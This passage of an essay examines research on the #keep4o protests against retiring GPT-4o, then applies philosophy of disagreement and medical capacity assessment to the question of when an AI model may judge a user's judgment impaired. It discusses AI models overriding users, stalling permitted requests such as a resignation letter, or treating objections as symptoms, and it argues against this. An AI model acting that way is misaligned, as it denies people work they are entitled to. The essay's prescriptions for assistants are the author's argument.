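Lai also used word lists to test whether posts about losing a choice tended to make a particular kind of protest. Posts that explicitly described losing a choice were about twice as likely as others to mention rights, consent or fair treatment (31% against 15%). They were only slightly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship (15% against 14%), and that difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that some people were protesting how OpenAI had treated them, not only the loss of a companion.

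However, the result is fragile because it comes entirely from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these posts used the language of rights. Another 41 posts described the loss of choice more mildly and mentioned rights no more often than the rest. The result is also somewhat circular, since a person who complains of being forced to switch models is already close to making a claim about rights.

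Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, which 6,270 accounts published between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and some gave two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust in the model or a continuing relationship with it | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
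| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Users cited attachment more often than any other reason, but most posts that gave a reason didn't mention it. Among the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, more asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions (46%) than asked for access to GPT-4o (42%).

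About 13% of the posts with demands objected to stigma, such as descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. These protesters knew that their objections could be read as symptoms, and they rejected that reading. Their rejection, like other denials, doesn't show whether they were addicted. Many objected to the inference that attachment was an illness rather than to the claim that they were attached, since 38% of these posts also gave trust or a relationship as a reason to keep the model.

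Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model under dispute, to sort the posts. In a preliminary check, five models and one person sorted the same 200 posts by reason and agreed with one another fairly well, but the published results don't show how closely GPT-4o mini's sorting matched theirs. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands in the same way, so the 13% figure is provisional.

Both studies sampled people who used a campaign hashtag, and the average account in Wu's sample posted about ten times, so the studies show what campaigners said, not what most GPT-4o users thought. Stated reasons can also differ from motives. A dependent user might mention rights because it sounds more respectable than loneliness, and some protesters may have asked GPT-4o to write their posts. Neither possibility would make a complaint false, but both mean that counting reasons can't show whether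 the complaints were sound.

### Testing the complaint about empathy

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. Each conversation had ten turns, and the researchers ran it five times with each of three OpenAI models, producing 2,100 replies. Software then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, three of which appear below.

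| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice, and both differences were significant. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm and was in acute distress, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When a user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

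Testing the protesters' claims about the models is a better way to disagree with them than calling their protest a symptom, because it addresses what they said. The test could have proved the protesters right, and Keeman and Keeman expected it to. Keeman and Keeman also published their scripts, so a protester who doubts the result can repeat the experiment or write fairer conversations. The test also revealed a fault in the newer models that someone who had dismissed the protest would have had no reason to look for.

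But the experiment doesn't show that the protesters were wrong. The instructions to all three models included the words "Be warm", which could have hidden the difference that users noticed. Keeman and Keeman accept that other instructions might have produced a different pattern. The average empathy scores were all close to 9, so the scale may have had little room to separate a good reply from an unusually perceptive one.

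The models tested also didn't quite match the ones protesters were comparing. GPT-5-mini is a small model, while many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 or, by 2026, with GPT-5.2. The researchers had included o4-mini by mistake. They tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, whereas the protesters had used later versions in ChatGPT. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the last version and withdrew it from developers in February 2026. Outsiders can therefore no longer test the model that protesters wanted back.

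The scores are also open to doubt because the first author founded the company that makes the scoring software, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human experts. The user's messages were the same whatever the model replied, so the experiment couldn't show how a real person would have reacted to a cold answer.

Keeman and Keeman nevertheless conclude that the protesters misdiagnosed what had changed. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more in quality and that people remember the best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it had no comparable following. They answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. An explanation is also hardly needed until someone has shown more firmly that the protesters were mistaken.

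### How attachment and a sound complaint can coexist

Keeman and Keeman also write that earlier research supports seeing the protest as "an attachment-driven grief reaction" and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The protest could have been both. A man grieving for his wife may be right that the hospital gave her the wrong dose, and the way to find out is to read her chart.

Some of the protesters' complaints were just as easy to check. VentureBeat reported that after the first protest, OpenAI had promised substantial notice before any future removal. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to give "plenty of notice". ChatGPT users got 15 days, while developers who used the chat version of GPT-4o got about three months. People can disagree about whether 15 days was enough, but the dates don't depend on how attached a user was.

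Users' attachment may even strengthen this complaint. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than others. If that holds for GPT-4o, its most dependent users had the most to gain from a slower removal. OpenAI could have accepted this point and still retired the model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o and with the same notice, yet the campaign was for GPT-4o. This is a little evidence that the protest was about more than a general loss of choice. GPT-4o had been the default model and had far more users to miss it, but something about the model itself probably mattered too, whether that was flattery or real quality.

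A blind comparison, in which protesters read replies from GPT-4o and its successor without knowing which was which, could have helped to separate these. If they had shown no preference, that would have weakened the complaint about lost warmth. A consistent preference for GPT-4o would have confirmed that they had noticed a real difference, but not that the model was good for them, because people also like flattery. For practical work, independent readers could have graded the stories or advertisements that the same users produced with each model.

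To learn whether GPT-4o was harming people, someone would have had to follow them after they lost it. Distress in the first days is weak evidence either way, since people would be upset to lose either a harmful dependence or a real source of support. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model from some randomly chosen subscribers two months before the rest, then asked both groups about their sleep, work, mood and friendships. If GPT-4o had been harming its defenders, those who lost it early should have been doing better than the others after two months, and worse if it had been helping them. The results might also have differed between lonely users and those who mainly used it for work, in which case neither explanation would have applied to everyone.

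OpenAI has not reported any such comparison, and it is now too late to run one in ChatGPT. Outsiders can still run blind tests with older versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that those versions will disappear on 14 January 2027.

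## Tests that a finding of impaired judgment could fail

The comparisons OpenAI could have run would have tested what GPT-4o's defenders said about the model. The claim that someone's judgment is impaired is about the person, so it needs different tests. Philosophers who study disagreement have worked on a simpler version of the problem, asking when people who have already answered a question may distrust someone else for answering it differently.

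### Splitting a restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a bill and divide it equally. One of them works out in his head that each owes $43, but a friend gets $45. When the two have disagreed before, each has been right equally often, and neither is more tired or drunk than the other tonight. Christensen concludes that the first diner should regard the two answers as about equally likely. He can't use his own answer as evidence that his friend made a mistake, because her answer casts doubt on his calculation.

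In the extreme version, she announces that each share is $450. Five shares of $43 come to $215, so she is asking each person for more than twice the whole bill, and the first diner can safely ignore her. But he seems to be rejecting her answer only because he is sure it is wrong, which he wasn't allowed to do before. Christensen explains that the diner has also compared her figure with the total. This check goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and she would surely have noticed the problem if she had done it too. He therefore has reason to think she used a less reliable method.

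Being very confident isn't enough by itself to justify a finding of impaired judgment. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and players must add three six-digit numbers to find out whether they have won. A man does the sum for his friend's ticket and is 99.9999% sure that it lost. His friend does the same sum and finds that it won. Unless she is joking, he should become much less confident, because he is as likely as she is to have added wrong.

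Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), calls the rule behind these verdicts *Independence*. Under this rule, when I assess how reliable someone's opinion is in order to decide whether to change my own, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to mine.

In a harder case for the rule, the first diner has done the sum on paper and checked it repeatedly with a calculator. His friend seems to have done the same but gets $45. Two people this careful almost never disagree, so one of them is probably joking, drunk or very confused. The diner can rule out most of these explanations for himself but not for her. He could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so he isn't relying on his answer of $43.

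An assistant can use this argument against a user who rejects its advice only if careful people rarely disagree about the question, and they often disagree about whether to leave a job. The assistant would also have to rule out faults in its own reasoning, which it can't do as easily as a diner can tell that he isn't joking. An ordinary objection is therefore like the answer of $45, whereas the earlier user's claim that her colleagues could hear her thoughts is closer to the answer of $450.

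Independence doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence. In Christensen's *Formulating Independence* (2019), a diner knows that his friend is bad at sums containing sevens, and he may consider the sevens on the bill when deciding how far to trust her. The principle also applies to a person's trust in herself. Alicia is 99% sure of her answer to a logic puzzle when she learns that she has taken a drug that makes people wrong in 30% of such cases, however clear-headed they feel. She should lower her confidence to about 70%, and she can't restore it by repeating the same reasoning. An assistant with a known tendency to see distress where there is none is in a similar position if it tries to confirm its impression by rereading the conversation.

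### Elga's equal weight view

The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a way to apply this idea. Before thinking a question through, I should estimate how likely I would be to be right if my friend and I disagreed. If my estimate is 50%, it should still be 50% once we disagree. The estimate can depend on circumstances, so if I already knew that she can't think straight in hot weather, I may trust myself more on a hot day. Elga's view also explains the extreme restaurant case, because I would have expected beforehand to be right if her answer struck me as absurd.

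Elga defended the view with an example about two friends who judge a long series of horse races. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she was the better judge, without ever learning the official results. The robot that counted every human veto as an error made the same mistake. An assistant would also make it if it treated each rejection of its advice as further evidence that its users judge badly.

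Elga allowed an exception for deep disagreements. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions, including whether people have souls. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, she needn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. Elga thought that if Ann set aside her views on all the related questions as well as on abortion, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Christensen doubts this, since Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. It would be dangerous for a doctor to apply the exception to a patient with a different religion and different ideas about a good death, since the doctor could give the patient's refusal less weight because of those differences alone.

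### Kelly's and Lord's objections

Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view lets people's opinions outweigh the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person correctly gives it 20%, another gives it 80%, and they compromise on 50%, although only one of them read the evidence properly. Christensen replies that the second person still has a separate reason to change his mind, namely the evidence he misread. That seems right, but it doesn't help either of them find out who misread it.

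Kelly also described a student who disagrees with a stranger about one claim in meteorology after another. It would be more natural for her to conclude that the stranger is unreliable than to lose confidence in all of the claims. Christensen accepts this and explains it with an example about almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are good ones, which are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right 1% of the time. A woman is sure that her almanac is good. If every claim is either true or false and the almanacs err independently, her confidence in a claim falls from 98% to 60% when a stranger's almanac contradicts it. After the two almanacs disagree on two more, unrelated claims, her confidence in the first rises above 99%, because the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac.

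A user who is wrong about the date, her job title and the name of her employer gives an assistant some reason to doubt her that doesn't depend on its advice. But this reasoning works only if the assistant already has grounds to trust its own information over hers. If both were equally doubtful, their disagreements would show only that one of them was unreliable. An assistant that sometimes invents facts can't assume that the unreliable one is the user.

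Kelly, in *Online Papers*, summarises a later chapter in which he rejects Independence altogether. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, offers counterexamples. In one, letters still arrive at your flat for a former tenant called Adams, and Priscilla, who sorts the post, believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do, and Lord thinks you may dismiss Priscilla's belief for that very reason. Someone who accepts Independence could reply that you may dismiss it because you have more evidence than she does. Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having better evidence but not say what it is.

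In a second case, your roommate Mark has seen everything you have seen and still thinks Adams lives there. Lord argues that your evidence entitles you to dismiss Mark's belief, and even to conclude that something is wrong with him, without first finding out whether he is drunk.

Lord is probably right that people with decisive evidence may keep their beliefs. But Priscilla made a sensible inference from the envelopes, so you have no reason to think she is impaired. Her case supports answering a mistaken person with evidence, as Lewis recommended. Only Mark's case supports a finding of impairment, and it relies on overwhelming evidence that both people can see. A judge rarely has evidence like that about whether a stranger should leave her job.

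Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and a revised principle. In one case, which Christensen discusses, a reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at a party and that, if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn then says that Peggy isn't there, and Boris ignores him. Christensen thinks Independence allows this because Boris can rely on the source's good record. If a husband tells a doctor that his wife is ill and will deny it, the doctor could reason as Boris did only if the husband had a good record on this subject and no reason to mislead anyone.

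*More Hope for Conciliationism* points out that philosophers haven't settled the wider question of whether evidence of our own fallibility should change our other beliefs. Judges can still use Independence as a safeguard, together with other tests.

### Naming what would count against impairment

Popper wanted people who propose a theory to agree beforehand on which observations would refute it. A judge can do the same for a finding of impairment by writing down, before hearing the person's reply, what would count against it. If the person then meets those conditions, the judge has to drop the finding or admit to changing the test.

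The test is useless if nobody could meet its conditions, or if meeting them amounts to agreeing with the judge, as with "She accepts that she needs rest." The conditions must also be ones that impaired people usually fail. Someone with a severe delusion may give the right date and home address, so those answers would be weak evidence of sound judgment about a decision that the delusion affects.

### Independent evidence

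The second test applies Christensen's principle to a case file. The judge sets aside the disputed refusal and everything inferred from it, then asks whether the remaining evidence supports the finding.

*Electroconvulsive Therapy Refusal in Severe Psychosis* describes a woman with paranoid schizophrenia whose doctors found that she lacked the capacity to decide about the treatment. Their evidence included persistent delusions, disorganised thinking and an inability to look after herself, but they also mentioned that she refused to be interviewed or to discuss the treatment. Without those refusals, there is still strong evidence that she was very ill. The evidence that she couldn't make this particular decision is weaker, because a patient who won't discuss a treatment gives doctors little chance to learn whether she understands its risks.

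Evidence of impaired judgment may look independent of the patient's refusal when it isn't. A nurse who knows that a patient has refused may start recording small oddities that she would otherwise have ignored. Almost anyone will seem strange to someone who looks for oddities long enough, as Mill complained of the lawyers in insanity trials. Evidence from before the dispute is less likely to have this problem.

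### Would the person's agreement have counted?

If someone can't weigh a decision, her "yes" is as doubtful as her "no". Whoever is assessing her should therefore imagine that she had agreed and ask whether anyone would then have questioned her ability. If nobody would have, her answer probably prompted the finding. This test has no single author. It resembles conservation of expected evidence but also covers what the assessor would have done after a "yes".

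Some bioethicists would reject the test. In the 1980s James Drane, and later Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argued that more dangerous choices should require a higher standard of competence. A patient could then be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* reports that legal and medical requirements also tend to rise with the severity and permanence of an intervention.

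Mark Wicclair replied that a dangerous choice may justify checking someone's abilities more carefully, but it doesn't mean that she needs greater abilities to make it. On this view, a judge can look harder at a risky refusal without assuming that the person is incompetent, and should look just as hard at a risky "yes".

### Testing the abilities the decision needs

English law already requires such a test, and NICE wants practitioners to keep it separate from insight. For this test, the Maudsley researchers used an interview that Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed. *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients* (Owen, Szmukler and colleagues, 2013) stresses that the interview has no total score and can't by itself show whether someone has capacity. A total would be misleading because an excellent memory doesn't make up for a delusion about the surgeon.

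The finding of impairment fails this test if the person can do what the decision requires, even if her choice seems unwise. The test can go wrong if the assessor treats disagreement with the doctor as a failure to appreciate the information. It can also favour articulate people over those who are frightened or have had little education. An assessor can reduce these problems by asking the person to say in her own words what she thinks would happen under each option.

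### A second judge who doesn't know about the objection

Forensic scientists have a good reason to hide some information from examiners, because it can change their conclusions. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match. Three experts now said that the prints didn't match, and a fourth couldn't decide. Five experts are too few to show how common such reversals are.

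A second judge could assess the person without learning that she objected or what the first judge concluded. If the second judge finds her able to decide, the first finding may have depended on her objection. But in a hospital that mainly assesses patients who refuse treatment, a request for an assessment reveals the refusal, so the second judge would also need files from patients who agreed.

Hiding the objection from the second judge may also hide the best evidence. The judge could first record an opinion without reading the objection, then read it and explain any change. Forensic scientists call a similar procedure sequential unmasking.

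### Recording outcomes

A judge who never learns what happened afterward can't know how often findings of impaired judgment are wrong. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. He could make the comparison only because researchers had recorded what later happened to the people.

Overriding people makes such records hard to keep. If a judge stops someone from resigning, nobody finds out how the resignation would have gone. Sometimes a court ruling lets people see what happens without the override. After the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), New York had to move 967 patients out of hospitals for the "criminally insane", where psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous to leave. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that only about a fifth of them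 assaulted anyone over the next four years. The psychiatrists had predicted dangerousness, not impaired judgment, but nobody would have discovered how often they were wrong if the patients had stayed in those hospitals.

A company that makes an assistant could get similar evidence more safely. In borderline cases with low stakes, it could randomly choose whether the assistant suggests waiting or simply helps, then ask users some months later how things turned out.

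### Later endorsement

People who override someone often expect her to thank them later. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will come to see the point of them. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that anyone acting paternalistically must be able to argue that the person overridden would accept the decision after recovering her reason. Geuss similarly required that people agree with a social critic's theory once they are free.

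An intervention may itself cause the person to approve of it later. Rawls imagined a psychological process that could convert people to a new religion against their wishes and leave them sincerely approving of it afterwards. He still thought it wrong to impose the process on them. He held that an intervention must also respond to an evident failure of reason and follow what is known of the person's lasting aims.

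The Maudsley researchers re-interviewed 94 of the 115 patients who had lacked capacity on admission, usually about four weeks later, and found that 35 had regained it. Of these, 29 (83%) said that the right decisions had been made on their behalf. Results were similar among the 21 who had regained capacity and had been treated under the Mental Health Act. Nineteen agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it, and 17 thought the decisions had been right for them.

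These patients could have faulted the doctors, and a few did, so the result is evidence in the doctors' favour. But the 29 are only a quarter of those who originally lacked capacity. Of the 49 patients who still lacked capacity and could answer the question, 20 (41%) approved. In another British study, only 40% of patients thought, a year later, that their involuntary admission had been justified, though nobody had tested their capacity when they answered.

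Patients may have approved because they hoped to go home sooner, although the interviewer stressed his independence from the ward. Patients who denied being ill also tended to do badly in the capacity interview, so the group of 35 may have left out some of the strongest critics. Assessing capacity before asking for opinions reduced bias in the interviewer but doesn't solve this problem. The researchers also had no comparison group of patients who had been free to refuse, and such patients might have approved just as often of being allowed to refuse.

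Approval can also be high when the treatment isn't meant to change anyone's opinions. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 52 of 58 people approved in retrospect of surgery for a brain haemorrhage. They included all 27 patients who answered for themselves and 25 of the 31 relatives and other representatives who answered for patients. The patients who did best were also the most likely to be able to answer, so their approval may be weak evidence of what the others would have thought.

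### Advance directives

An advance directive avoids manufactured consent because the person writes it before the treatment. It can also serve as the first test, with the person naming the signs herself. Someone with bipolar disorder might write that if she sleeps three hours a night and starts giving away money, her sister should take her to hospital even if she objects.

In a British survey published in 2021, 463 of 565 people with bipolar disorder (82%) supported directives that would let others overrule them during a future episode. The evidence on whether planning ahead reduces coercion is mixed. In a 2004 trial, 13% of patients with a joint crisis plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 27% of those without one. A larger trial in 2013 found almost no difference (18% against 20%).

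Someone also has to decide when a directive applies. Three nights of bad sleep might be the start of an episode or the result of a new baby. The directive's author may also have changed her mind, and her earlier opinion doesn't take priority just because it came first. Elga thought that people should weigh their own past opinions much as they weigh other advisers' opinions, by asking which self was more likely to be right. A directive helps most if it describes signs that other people can observe and lets its author cancel it while she is well.

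A user could leave similar instructions with an assistant. She might ask it not to send emails to her employer between midnight and morning. The assistant could then hold her to her own rule without having to diagnose her.

### Applying the tests to the resignation letter

Suppose the assistant still wonders whether burnout has impaired the judgment of the user who wants her resignation letter tonight. It asks how long her savings would last, when she first thought of leaving, and what the best reason for waiting would be. It tells her that it is asking because she mentioned weeks of bad sleep, and that her answers could settle its doubts. Before asking, it decides to drop its suspicion if her figures add up, the plan is older than the sleep problem, and she can explain why the case for waiting doesn't persuade her.

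She replies that she has $24,000 and spends $3,000 a month. She pastes in a message she wrote to a friend in April, months before she began sleeping badly. She says the best reason to wait is that a third transfer request might succeed, but she would still have the same manager until January. She has met all three conditions, so the assistant should write the letter. It can still advise her to wait, but it can no longer call her calmness a symptom.

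If she actually spends $8,000 a month, her savings will last three months. She has made a mistake, which isn't the same as being impaired. The assistant should show her the calculation. If she takes the new figure into account and still wants to leave, she has given good evidence that she can weigh the decision.

Different answers would not clear her. Suppose she writes that she has slept two hours a night for a week and has never felt better. She has put most of her savings into a company she thought of on Tuesday, and she says there can be no reason to wait because the plan can't fail. These are recognised signs of mania, and they would be just as worrying if she had agreed to wait. The assistant still can't diagnose her, but it has good reason to state its concerns and urge her to see a doctor quickly. It could also suggest that she show the plan to someone who knows her when she is well.

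A bad answer alone would be much weaker evidence of impairment. Suppose 70% of impaired users and 10% of others fail to give sensible answers, some because they are in a hurry or dislike being questioned. If the assistant initially put the chance of impairment at 5%, a failure would raise it to 27% and a sensible answer would lower it to 1.7%. An assistant that treated every user who failed as impaired would be wrong about most of them.

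### When there is only text, or no test at all

An assistant can't see whether a user is drunk or whether someone is standing behind her, and she may make up the savings she claims to have. But it can ask for details that she could check herself, compare her answers with earlier conversations if she has let it keep them, and see whether her anger fades when it stops mentioning burnout.

A model's developer can run tests that aren't possible within a single conversation. For example, it could take a thousand conversations and replace each user's objection with "All right, I'll wait", changing nothing else. A separate copy of the model would then judge whether the user in each version was able to decide. If it found far more users impaired in the original versions, ordinary objections were probably causing those findings. The copy may share the first model's other faults, so passing this test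 wouldn't show that the model's findings were accurate.

Questions also burden the user. Most people who want a resignation letter don't need an interview first, and a user who declines to explain herself hasn't failed a test. The assistant should ask only if it has some evidence of impairment and the answers could change what it does.

When no test is possible, the assistant may still keep its opinion. Christensen considers a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone else is deluded and who disputes almost everything that others could use to assess him. If people had to give way unless they had independent evidence that they were more reliable, this man could force them to doubt nearly all their beliefs. Christensen therefore suggests that people should give way only to the extent that they have independent reason to think the other person is equally reliable.

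That rule covers what to believe, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide for another person. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* notes that most legal systems presume adults are capable unless there is evidence that they aren't. An assistant should presume the same, even if it is confident that its advice is good. The presumption matters most when an assistant knows little about someone, because the assistant could otherwise treat its ignorance as a reason to take over.

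High stakes are a reason to look for more evidence and to choose steps that can be undone, but they don't make impairment more likely. If someone writes that she has taken an overdose, the assistant should urge her to call emergency services at once, without first assessing her judgment. Drafting a resignation letter carries little risk, because the user can delete it. Sending it is more serious, because her employer may not let her take the resignation back. An assistant that can send email should therefore write the draft when she asks and confirm before sending it. The effects of waiting can't always be undone either, since she may lose a job elsewhere.
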